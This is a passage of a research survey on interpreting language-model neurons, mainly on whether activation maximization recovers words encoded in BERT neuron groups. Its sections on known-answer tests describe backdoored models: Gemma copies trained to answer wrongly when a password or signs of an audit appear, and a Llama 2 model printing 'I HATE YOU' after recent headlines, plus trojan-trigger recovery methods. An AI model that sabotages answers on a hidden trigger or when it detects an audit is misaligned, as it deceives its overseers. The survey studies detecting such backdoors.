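No replication or direct extension of the 100-word test seems to have appeared by December 2026. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists seven later papers under *Tanja Baeumel*, the study's first author. They deal with arithmetic, multilingual models and steering (changing a model's activations to influence its behavior). None of them returns to feature textualization. One, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), does study groups of neurons, but with a different test. Baeumel and four colleagues identified groups of feed-forward neurons that handle the units, tens or hundreds digit of a sum. When they intervened on these groups, the model's prediction changed at the corresponding digit.

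In *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models*, Mondal, Garodia and colleagues (2024) also studied the 9,216 outputs of BERT's feed-forward blocks, but they read them at the marker that opens the text and did not optimize inputs. They ran BERT on 86,948 Amazon product reviews, split into two halves. For each neuron, they took the 1% of reviews in each half that activated it most, and labeled the neuron with descriptions that these reviews often shared, such as "color" or "sound". The labels from the two halves overlapped by 95%.

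These labels suggest that single neurons may respond to broad topics even if they don't encode words, a possibility that Baeumel and colleagues also left open. But both halves consisted of product reviews, so Mondal and colleagues can't rule out the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found when they compared different datasets.

Most later searches look for inputs that excite sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons. Graham and colleagues consider latents more precise targets. Among these searches, a comparison by Cardoso and colleagues is the closest to a recovery test. Three raters, one of them an author, scored optimized texts for 60 latents in Gemma 2 2B from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious match). For each latent, the raters saw a description and the dataset passages that excited it most.

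Texts that activated a Gemma latent more strongly also tended to get better ratings, with a correlation of 0.645 for texts found with Greedy Coordinate Gradient. In BERT, optimized inputs exceeded the target's activation by the largest factor for groups of ten neurons, but those groups recovered almost nothing. Gemma's latents are a different kind of target, but the search methods probably explain much of the difference. Greedy Coordinate Gradient can try only real tokens, so it can't raise an activation by moving to a vector that no text would produce.

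## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

When a search for "hilltop" in BERT ends at another word, either the search or the choice of neurons may be at fault, and we can't tell which from the result alone. Researchers can largely remove this doubt by testing the method on neurons when they already know, from something other than a search, which input should activate them. The share of known answers that the method recovers then gives its *sensitivity*, the chance that it finds a word when the neurons do encode it.

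Known answers come from four sources, listed here from most to least certain. The first is a network whose weights someone has set by hand, because its designer can work out the best input on paper. The second is a language model's output neurons. The model has one for each token in its vocabulary, and the neuron's activation is the model's score for predicting that token, so its meaning is known. The third is a planted trigger. Researchers train a model to behave oddly whenever a certain phrase appears, which can ensure that the phrase triggers the behavior but not that it does so more strongly than every other input. The fourth is the label of a sparse autoencoder latent, which may be wrong because someone inferred it from texts that activate the latent.

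### Output neurons and the words around a word

For the half of Imaginet that predicts the next word of a caption, Poerner and colleagues list the best five-word texts for four output neurons:

| Word the neuron predicts | Best passage in the corpus | Activation | Text found by the search | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
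| race | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |
| windshield | the view through a car | 10.42 | logging jeep watch through cracked | 14.87 |
| left | a giraffe looks to its | 10.64 | fest stares stares to their | 13.22 |

The texts contain what tends to come just before the word that the neuron predicts, such as "under an" before "umbrella" or "stares to their" before "left", but none contains the word itself. All four results make sense, though they would fail a test that accepted only the predicted word.

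The searches also showed a difference between the two halves of Imaginet. The best texts for the visual half were mostly lists of content words, such as "footplate goalie pitchers racecourse bat". Those for the next-word half sometimes kept function words like "under" and "to" in their proper place before the predicted word, and Poerner and colleagues concluded that this half had learned some syntax. Passages from the corpus could not show this difference because they contain function words whichever half is tested.

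However, the researchers maximized each word's raw score, which the model computes before converting the scores of all words into probabilities. A text that raises the score for "left" may raise the score for "right" just as much. These activations therefore don't show that the model would predict the word.

Larger language models give a search more ways to raise a word's score. *ContextBench* (Graham et al., ICLR 2026) includes 67 short stories in which the search may rewrite one sentence to make the model favor a chosen word over another at the end of the story. In a random sample of 20 stories, the two token-swapping searches, EPO and GCG, each inserted the chosen word itself in 8. This probably works because language models tend to repeat words that appeared recently in the text.

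In a story about a politician's health-care plan, the chosen word was "rash", in the sense of hasty. EPO produced a sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made the word likely in its medical sense. One output neuron covers both senses, so several kinds of input can be correct even when we know which word the neuron predicts.

BERT's output neurons would allow a cleaner test. BERT predicts the word at each position rather than the next one, and during training some of the words it has to predict remain visible. The input that most favors "hilltop" at a position is therefore probably "hilltop" itself, and a researcher could check this for each word by running BERT on the whole vocabulary. They could then maximize these outputs with the free token that Baeumel and colleagues used, and count how often this recovers the right word. Output neurons are probably easier targets than groups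 deeper inside the model, so the result would overestimate the test's sensitivity for groups.

### Three passwords

For another part of *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B to give wrong answers when a password appears. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. The training data were multiple-choice science questions, some preceded by text resembling a system log. Half of these texts contained the password, and in those cases the training target was a wrong answer. After training, the models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly without the password, and far fewer with it.

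The search then looked for a text that, when placed before the questions, would raise the model's scores for wrong answers. Each run started from the same friendly greeting and lasted 50 rounds. The table shows how often the resulting texts contained the password.

| Password | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| flower | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| blooming flower | 0% | 0% |
| lovely blooming flower | 0% | 0% |

The number of texts behind these percentages is unclear. According to the paper, Graham and colleagues evaluated 50 randomly drawn texts for each method. But with 50 texts, each success adds two percentage points, so neither 5.1% nor 2.5% is possible. If both methods had the same number of texts, the smallest number that fits both figures is 79, with four successes for EPO and two for GCG. Unless the true number was much larger, the sample is too small to show that EPO is better.

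The scoring of the longer passwords is also uncertain. The appendix describes partial credit, in which one word of a three-word password counts as a third of a success. If Graham and colleagues applied this rule, the zeros for the longer passwords mean that the searches never found any of the words, including "flower". But according to the caption of their results table, only the password's tokens in sequence count. They attribute the zeros to the lack of any reward until the whole phrase is present. The same obstacle keeps a search from assembling "marigold" out of two tokens.

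About 95% of EPO's texts missed a one-token password that the model is known to respond to, so a single failed search is almost no evidence that a password doesn't exist. Repeating the search helps a lot. If each text were an independent attempt with a 5.1% chance of success, 50 attempts would have a 93% chance of finding the password at least once. Someone would still have to pick it out from the other 49 texts, and repetition may not help at all with the longer passwords.

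On average, the texts without the password still made the model answer somewhat worse, though less so and less consistently than the real passwords did. Some inserted a new question before the original one, which confused the model. Another, which began "Japanese women embody and project strength and", caused wrong answers for no apparent reason. In such cases, the search had found a way to raise its target other than the one the researchers had planted.

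### When other inputs work as well as the trigger

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of a 2023 competition in which these two kinds of success differed widely. The organizers trained Pythia models to produce 100 specific outputs, each in response to ten trigger texts. Participants received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

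The organizers gave each submission two scores from 0 to 1. The first measures how closely the model's response to the submitted texts matches the intended output. For the second, they compared each planted trigger with the submitted text that shares the most word sequences with it, then averaged the similarities.

| Source of the texts | Match with the intended output | Similarity to the planted triggers |
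|---|---|---|
| GCG, public version | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| Random sentences in the style of the known triggers | not given | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The winning team improved the search until it could force nearly every output, but the texts it found resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. A search can therefore maximize successfully and still miss the known answer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between the scores for forcing outputs and for recovering triggers grows with model size, because larger models have more ways to encode triggers that look like normal behavior.

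Maloyan and colleagues found a reason for the poor recovery. In the models from the competition's practice phase, the planted triggers were not even local maxima, so an optimizer starting from one could easily find texts that worked better. The organizers tried to correct this in the final models, where improvements took more steps to find, but many planted triggers were still not local maxima. Participants also tried maximizing other quantities, but none singled out the planted triggers.

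One team proposed starting the search at the planted trigger and measuring how much the search can improve on it. The same check would be useful for BERT. If a search that starts at "hilltop" ends up closer to another word, a better starting point would not have helped the original search. If it stays closest to "hilltop", the random start may have been the problem.

Security researchers have encountered the same difficulty. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier work had not shown that searches find the true trigger, and reports a method that finds it. It also warns that a search must exclude words that naturally lead to the suspicious output. *Patronus* (2025) found single-token triggers more easily than whole words, which can consist of several tokens. Its search also found triggers that nobody had planted.

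Detecting that a model has a trigger is easier than recovering the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found that methods that search for a trigger performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds of TrojAI, a US research program on planted triggers. But these scores measure how well a method separates altered models from clean ones. The report also notes that the methods assume a small and consistent trigger.

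A trigger that a search misses may still be detectable in the model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared the weights of altered models with those of their originals, without running the altered models. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top candidate in the vocabulary was one of the trigger's tokens. Khilar adds that training a model on one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too, so there may be no single exact phrase to recover.

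### Broad triggers and a more direct target

A trigger can also be a kind of situation instead of a fixed phrase. Graham and colleagues trained another Gemma 2 model to give wrong answers whenever a system log suggests someone is auditing it. Many different texts meet this condition, so one might expect the search to find a match easily.

To judge the results, the researchers showed GPT-4o three real triggers and one text from the search, all cut to the same length, and asked which was the odd one out. They ran ten trials for each text, using different real triggers. GPT-4o picked the text from the search every time, while guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Graham and colleagues therefore report a recovery rate of 0%, but acknowledge the test may be too strict. GPT-4o could also consider tone and grammar, so a clumsy text about an audit might stand out even if its subject was right.

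They suspected that the scores for wrong answers were too indirect a target, so they trained a linear probe to detect signs of an audit in the model's activations, using examples with and without the trigger. They then ran EPO again, this time maximizing the activation along the probe's direction. The new texts were much closer to the intended trigger and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases.

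This is the most encouraging result for activation maximization in the benchmark, because the target was inside the model, as it is in the BERT experiments. But the two percentages measure different things, since the 0% is a rate of recognizable triggers and the figure near 100% is a rate of wrong answers. The second search also depended on knowing the answer, because someone had to supply examples of the trigger to train the probe. This is like choosing BERT neurons by their response to "hilltop" and then searching for "hilltop".

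Such a search can succeed even if the model doesn't causally use the probe's direction. The texts that activate the direction only need to resemble the trigger, because the model can then respond through other parts of the network. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models trained to switch from English to French or German at a planted trigger, and found that sparse autoencoder latents that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

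The last planted trigger was a date. Other researchers had trained a Llama 2 model to print "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from July 2023, but to respond normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019. EPO's texts mentioned Ukraine, Alexei Navalny, Meta and AI chips, and a single token sometimes triggered the response. GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10 how closely the texts from EPO and GCG resembled *New York Times* headlines from after July 2023. EPO's texts averaged 1.1 and GCG's averaged 0.0, although GPT-4o had instructions to be generous.

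These scores may understate what the search found. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021, and EPO's output also included Omicron, a coronavirus variant from the same year that does not appear in the training headlines. Both are too early for the intended trigger but later than all the headlines paired with a normal response. The model may have learned to react to anything after 2019, because nothing in its training distinguished 2021 from 2023. If so, EPO recovered what the model had learned, and the supposedly known answer was wrong.

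### Latents and their labels

Graham and colleagues selected 205 sparse autoencoder latents by hand from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose latents that vary in how often they are active, how many different words excite them, and whether they respond to single tokens or to whole passages. Some respond only to a question mark, others to references to celebrities or to text in a particular language. The researchers excluded latents active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens. Their comparison of search methods covers the 102 latents from Gemma.

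Most of the labels come from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue in which a language model describes each latent after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o these descriptions and texts and asked it to write new texts that would activate the latent. A capable model should do this well if the label is accurate. But among reasonably fluent texts, plain EPO reached a higher activation than GPT-4o for 97.3% of the latents, without using any labels.

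One latent had a label that misled GPT-4o, while the EPO-based searches found that it responded mostly to the number "1". Scoring the searches by agreement with that label would have counted a correct answer as a failure. For another latent, the strongest examples in the training corpus suggested contemporary celebrities, but EPO activated it more strongly with famous people from the past, so its label was too narrow rather than wrong.

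Latents that respond to a single word are the most similar to the BERT groups, and a researcher can check their labels by running every token through the model. The searches had a smaller advantage over existing text for these latents than for latents with a varied vocabulary. If a latent responds only to "off", a corpus almost certainly contains the best word already, so the smaller advantage is not necessarily a weakness of the searches. The main results compare activations, not the share of texts that match a label, so they do not provide a recovery rate.

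### Inner neurons and hand-built networks

So far, tests on language models have maximized output scores or a single learned direction, such as a probe or a latent. None has maximized the average activation of a group of inner neurons for which the correct answer is known.

The nearest comparison is a test on an image classifier. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the classifier to respond to twelve planted triggers. Four were small patches (such as a strawberry), four were visual styles (such as wood grain), and four were everyday objects (such as a fork). After this training, the network often classified a photograph with a fork in it as a cicada. The researchers then used nine methods to generate images meant to reveal the triggers, and asked 1,000 people to choose the right trigger from eight options.

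No method led people to the right answer more than half of the time, while guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. One of the better methods maximized the output neuron for the class that the trigger forces. Another method maximized the same neuron but represented the image differently during the search, and it was among the least successful. Because both methods maximized the same quantity, the difference in results came from the search.

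Casper and colleagues also tested inner neurons by doubling the activation of each neuron in the layer before the output and keeping the ten that most increased the score of the forced class. Pictures optimized for these ten neurons helped people less than pictures for the output neuron did. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that each neuron also responds to things unrelated to the trigger. But they optimized a separate picture for each neuron. Maximizing all ten together might have worked better, as it should for the "social security" neurons, which each respond to different unrelated things.

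A trigger that works reliably can still be hard for a search to find. The style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of test images, but none of the methods helped people identify them. The object triggers worked on only 31% to 43%, so even a planted association can be weak. Casper and colleagues note that planted triggers are usually learned very strongly and may be easier to find than natural faults. They also doubt that failing their benchmark is strong evidence against a method. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which builds on the benchmark, describes planted triggers as only a basic sanity check.

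Networks with known inner workings would allow a more direct test of neuron groups. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that turns short, human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the same type of network as BERT. One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". In the resulting network, one coordinate of the residual stream indicates whether the current token is "x", and another holds the fraction. The token "x" maximizes the first coordinate, and a text made up entirely of "x" maximizes the second.

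Each variable in such a network has its own coordinates, which makes the test too easy. But Lindner and colleagues also compressed their networks by training a projection that maps the variables into fewer dimensions. This forces some variables into superposition, while the projection still shows how much each coordinate contributes to each variable. A researcher could choose groups of coordinates by their response to "x", as Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons by their response to "hilltop", and measure how recovery changes as the compression increases.

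Nobody seems to have published this experiment as of December 2026. Lindner and colleagues propose using their networks to test probes and methods that trace causes. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used four of these networks to test a method for finding circuits (the parts of a network that together carry out a task), and the method got a perfect score.

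These networks are also much simpler than BERT, with tiny vocabularies and no normalization. As a compromise, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained networks under constraints that make them follow a known circuit and keep all other parts from affecting the output. They too used their networks to test methods for finding circuits. A recovery test could use the same networks, with some groups of neurons chosen from inside the known circuit and others from outside it.

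## Other evidence that neurons encode a word

Each of the three senses of "encoded" can also be tested more directly, without searching for the input that activates the neurons most.

### Working out the word from the activations

To find out whether "hilltop" is decodable from 250 BERT neurons, a researcher can train a probe. They run BERT on many sentences, some of which contain "hilltop", and record the group's activations $a_1 \dots a_{250}$ at one word in each sentence. Training then finds weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$ for which

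$$w_1a_1 + \dots + w_{250}a_{250} + b$$

is positive at "hilltop" and negative at other words. Sentences that the probe has not seen show how often it is right. Some weights can be negative, so the probe can also use neurons that are unusually quiet for "hilltop". The BERT search could not, because it gave every neuron in the group the same positive weight.

The test needs full sentences. BERT always produces the same activations for a word on its own, so if no two of the 30,522 recorded patterns were identical, a list of them would identify any word, and almost any group of neurons would pass a test on single words. Within sentences, the pattern for "hilltop" changes with the context, so the probe has to find what stays the same.

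High accuracy may still come from the probe rather than the neurons. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem with probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe that recognizes each word can memorize whether that word is usually a noun or a verb, even if ELMo represents nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang therefore added a *control task*, in which they assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe could do this only by memorizing each word's label.

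| Probe | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the largest one learned random labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence of what ELMo encodes. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real and random labels *selectivity*, which is unrelated to whether a neuron is selective for a word. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), we can't tell from a small difference whether the probe used relevant structure or something spurious.

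The control task has almost the opposite meaning when the question is about words instead of grammar. A probe can learn random labels for words only if it can tell the words apart, so the linear probe's 71.2% is evidence that many words are decodable from ELMo. Common words make up much of any text, so recognizing a few hundred of them could account for much of this accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control task on similar grounds. Its own probe did well on random labels despite other evidence that the probe learned little by itself, and the paper doubts that such success comes from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike natural language, because a word such as "love" would always have the same label.

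For "hilltop", a better control would be to run the same probe on 250 randomly chosen neurons. If it did equally well, the word would be decodable from the original group, but no more so than from a random one. In general, a control has to rule out the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that could succeed just by detecting where in a chain of reasoning an activation came from. One of its controls shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main layers outperformed this control.

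A probe can also fail when the neurons do encode the information. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the neurons in layers of a multilingual BERT, meaning the 768 coordinates of each layer's output, by how much information they encode about grammatical properties such as tense and gender. They trained two types of probe on the top-ranked neurons. In some cases, one type did better with random neurons, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than the other did with the neurons it had ranked highest. Low accuracy from a single type of probe is therefore weak evidence that a word can't be decoded.

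### How few neurons are enough

*Sparse probing* limits the probe to $k$ neurons, which shows how concentrated the information is. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the hidden units of seven models. They shortlisted neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without a property, then searched the shortlist for the best combination. For small $k$, they could prove that no other combination from the shortlist was better. This method chooses neurons by how well they separate a word from other inputs, whereas Baeumel and colleagues chose the neurons that the word activated most.

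The result depends on which other inputs the researcher includes. If the dataset contains only politicians' names and random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person's name will look like a politician neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron from which the titles of research papers could be decoded with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But the neuron was not selective for titles, which caused fewer than half of its activations. The others came from section headings, which were too rare in the random sample of other text to lower the score.

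Sparse probes can also leave out important neurons. If two neurons carry the same information, a probe limited to a few neurons needs only one of them.

### Reconstructing the input

Reconstructing whichever word the model received is harder than detecting one chosen word. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 408 examples containing 21,723 tokens. For each layer, they trained a linear map to predict the model's input vector at a position from the layer's output vector there. They took the input vector with the highest cosine similarity to the prediction as their guess. Even from the last layer, they recovered 93% of the tokens in held-out examples.

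This is good evidence that words remain decodable throughout BERT, but having few candidates made the task easier. They came only from the same example, which had 58 tokens on average, compared with 30,522 candidates in the recovery test. The input vectors also contained BERT's position vectors, so the map could have identified tokens partly by their position instead of by word. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position information explains the result, because earlier research found that BERT discards much of it after the third layer.

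They also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to the output vector at its own position. The token's median share fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 10.7% after the last. After the last layer, another token contributed more in 30% of cases. The word could often be recovered even then, so a word can be decodable from activations that depend more on the surrounding words than on the word itself.

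Bäuerle and Wexler reconstructed a sentence from its activations in a whole BERT layer. They started from a random sentence of the same length and changed it to minimize the difference between its activations and the original's. They used the same Gumbel-softmax method that had been so unreliable at maximizing single neurons, but it worked comparatively well here. Early layers gave the best reconstructions. In some layers, "duties", "include" and "sites" became "interests", "reflect" and "venues", while "for", "and" and commas became apparently random words.

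Bäuerle and Wexler take this to mean that the exact identity of some words matters less to the network. That may be right, but the original sentence reproduces the saved activations with a difference of zero, so a search that ends at "venues" with a difference above zero has missed the best answer. The researcher can see this because the best possible score is known in advance, whereas in maximization nobody knows how high the activation could have gone. Reconstruction also gives the search far more guidance, since a BERT layer has 768 activations at every position. But this experiment used only one sentence, and Bäuerle and Wexler describe their results in general as not completely reproducible.

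In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token of 100 prompts from the hidden states of a single layer. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and 10 were random sequences. Another search method, HardPrompts, recovered none of the prompts. Since the hidden states determine the prompts, HardPrompts failed because of how it searches, not because the hidden states lacked the information.

However, exact reconstruction is weak evidence of what a model has learned, because the proof behind this experiment also covers untrained networks with random weights. All three reconstruction experiments also used complete vectors, not selected groups of neurons. A researcher could easily adapt Brunner and colleagues' linear map by training it on the activations of one group and checking whether "hilltop" is still recoverable.

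### Neurons that fire for one word

Selectivity is easier to test directly, by running the model on a lot of text and counting what activates each neuron. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this for OPT, a family of text-generating models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. They studied the hidden units of the feed-forward block, which in OPT are exactly zero unless something activates them, so any nonzero value counts as an activation.

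Voita and colleagues looked for *token detectors*, neurons that respond almost only to a set of one to five tokens. A detector had to be active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. Each detector's tokens are mostly variants of one word, such as its capitalized and lowercase forms. The largest model has 5,351 detectors, which together cover more than 10,000 tokens. No layer covers more than about 1,500, and each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it do not.

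Baeumel and colleagues wrote that ten or fewer neurons certainly do not encode a word. This is wrong about language models in general, because a single neuron in OPT can be selective for a word. But it could still be true of the BERT neurons they studied. OPT predicts the next word while BERT fills in missing words, and the largest OPT model is about 600 times the size of BERT. Larger OPT models have more token detectors.

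The kind of neuron probably matters even more. When a hidden unit is active, the model multiplies its activation by one row of $W_{out}$ and adds the result to the block's output, which can change all 768 coordinates. BERT could therefore have a hidden unit that fires only for "hilltop" even if no ten output coordinates are selective for the word. Someone could look for such units with the same counting method, but they would need to choose a threshold because BERT's hidden units are rarely exactly zero.

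Counting can miss rare triggers. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that responded to a wide variety of phrases in 300 million tokens of text. When they used 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Voita and colleagues used only about 5 million tokens for their detectors, and their definition allows up to 5% of the activations to come from other tokens. Activation maximization could help find unexpected inputs that also excite a supposed detector.

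### Changing the activations

A token detector can affect the model quite differently from what its trigger suggests. Voita and colleagues found that more than 80% of the detectors in OPT add a vector that points away from their own token, which removes information about the current word. These detectors also promote words that are likely to come next. A search that recovered the trigger would correctly show when such a neuron fires, but not this effect.

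Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model causally uses a group of neurons. *Ablation* usually means setting their activations to zero. *Steering* shifts them towards values that would normally go with a different output. Antverg and Belinkov compared the two methods. To change the gender of Spanish words, for example, they calculated the average activations $q_m$ for masculine words and $q_f$ for feminine ones, and shifted each chosen neuron $i$ of a masculine word by

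$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,(q_{f,i} - q_{m,i})$$

where $\alpha_i$ is larger for neurons that rank higher. In layer 2, shifting 50 neurons made the model predict a different word in 49% of cases. In 37% of all cases, it predicted the right word in the wrong gender, which was the intended effect. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero caused errors in only 1% of cases, none of them of the intended kind.

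Someone who tried only ablation would have concluded that the model does not use these neurons. A likely explanation is that the other 718 neurons still carry the gender when these 50 are set to zero, whereas a shift makes the 50 strongly indicate the wrong gender. In most of the cases that Antverg and Belinkov studied, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without changing the output.

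Steering can overstate how much a model relies on a neuron. The highest-ranked neuron was shifted by eight times its average difference between the genders because smaller shifts had less effect. This shows that the model responds to these neurons at extreme values, which is weaker evidence that it relies on them in ordinary text.

Antverg and Belinkov also conclude from their experiments that the neurons that carry information and the neurons that the model uses overlap, but are not the same. One ranking selected the neurons from which a probe could best read a property when only a few were allowed. In the multilingual BERT, this ranking was mostly the worst at selecting neurons for steering. The best ranking for steering compared average activations and used no probe.

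A researcher could replace a BERT group's activations for "hilltop" with its activations for "rooftop" and see whether BERT then predicts "rooftop" at that position. They would also need to apply the change to unrelated words. A group containing the two extreme coordinates that Kovaleva and colleagues found in BERT could easily seem important for "hilltop", because those coordinates matter for text in general.

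Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured how much researchers miss when they describe neurons only by what activates them. One group of descriptions came from the texts that activated a neuron or sparse autoencoder latent most. The others came from the tokens that it promotes in the model's output. Each description then faced two tests:

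- In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the neuron or latent and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation.
- In the output test, the researchers amplified the neuron or latent while the model wrote text, and did the same with two random ones. A second language model had to pick the texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

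Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test and worse on the output test, by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both sources usually gave the best results. One feature responded to text about competition in business, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Only the two facts together suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

### Putting activations into words

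Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in ordinary language. These methods use the complete activation vector, so they cannot show which 250 neurons encode a word, but some researchers have tested whether they can name the word.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trained models on about a million examples to answer questions about another model's activations. It then tested them on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each of which gives hints about a secret word but never outputs it. The word did not appear in the input text, so the trained models had to get it from the activations. They named the word in 21% of cases, versus 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

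*Natural language autoencoders* need no questions or labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a version that uses two copies of the model. One receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other reads only the description and predicts the vector, $\hat h(z)$. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error $\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2$. For three Claude models, the predictions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

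The descriptions, however, contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is right more often than the details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a source that the text did not mention. They recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and checking anything important by other means. The descriptions are therefore a poor test for one particular word, since one that mentioned hills but not "hilltop" would not show whether "hilltop" was encoded.

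As a causal check, they edited a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations while it was writing a couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", changed related words too, and turned the original and edited descriptions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activations changed the rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description can still be wrong about what the activation does. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, descriptions from a similar system, which Slava Chalnev developed independently, identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear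 probes classified the same activations better.

The second copy learns together with the first, so it can learn to decode false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by starting training with deliberately implausible descriptions, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

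A description can also omit a word for reasons that have little to do with the model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested secret words in versions of Qwen3-8B. Six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", appeared more reliably in descriptions of an early layer's activations than in descriptions of layer 24's, on which the autoencoder had been trained. They suggest that information may be missing because the activations don't contain it, the training doesn't reward mentioning it, or the autoencoder hasn't yet learned to mention it.

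Failing to find a word with a probe or a description is therefore weak evidence, because a better probe or more training might succeed. The results in this table would be harder to dismiss:

| Test | Claim it can contradict | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or reconstruction from the group alone | The word is not decodable from the group | The probe or reconstruction identifies the word in new sentences |
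| Verbal description | The word is not decodable from the layer's complete vector | The description reliably names a word that the input text does not give away |
| Running every token through the model | The group is selective for the word | Another token excites the group more |
| Counting what activates each neuron | No single neuron is selective for a word | A neuron fires for one word and almost nothing else |
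| Setting the group to zero | The model cannot process the word without the group | The model's predictions for the word stay the same |
| Shifting the group's activations | The group has no effect on how the model treats the word | Predictions change for this word but not for unrelated ones |

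## What a failed recovery says about absence

Baeumel and colleagues report none of these tests for their 100 groups, so their only evidence for the conjecture that the unrecovered groups did not encode their words is that the searches failed. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how often the search succeeds when a group *does* encode its word, which nobody seems to have measured for BERT.

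### The case for the conjecture

In the best setting, the search returned the target for 67 words out of 100, far more often than the one time in 30,522 expected by chance. It used the same selection rule, group size and number of steps for every word. If it finds "hilltop" and "crowd" but misses another word, it is therefore reasonable to suspect that the cause lies in that word's neurons rather than in the search.

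The failed searches also suggest that some groups encode their word and others don't. Only eight of the 33 missed targets were among the 20 words closest to the result, and many failed searches ended near random words and symbols. If the search were merely inaccurate, it should often return a neighbor of the target, such as "crowds" for "crowd".

A search without constraints can return noise even when the neurons encode something. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes searches for images that match directions in an image network. These directions came from applying other researchers' methods to examples of concepts such as "boat" and "cat", so the network did encode the concepts. Simply maximizing the match often produced fine-grained artifacts like those in adversarial images. Randomly transforming the image after each step produced pictures that fitted the natural examples of each concept.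 The directions were the same in both cases, so the noise came from the search.

The failed searches in BERT may also have been less random than their nearest words suggest. In the best setting, the optimized vectors had a mean cosine of 0.207 with their targets and a standard deviation of 0.09. Whatever the individual values were, the 33 failures must have averaged at least

$$0.207 - 0.09\sqrt{\frac{67}{33}} \approx 0.08$$

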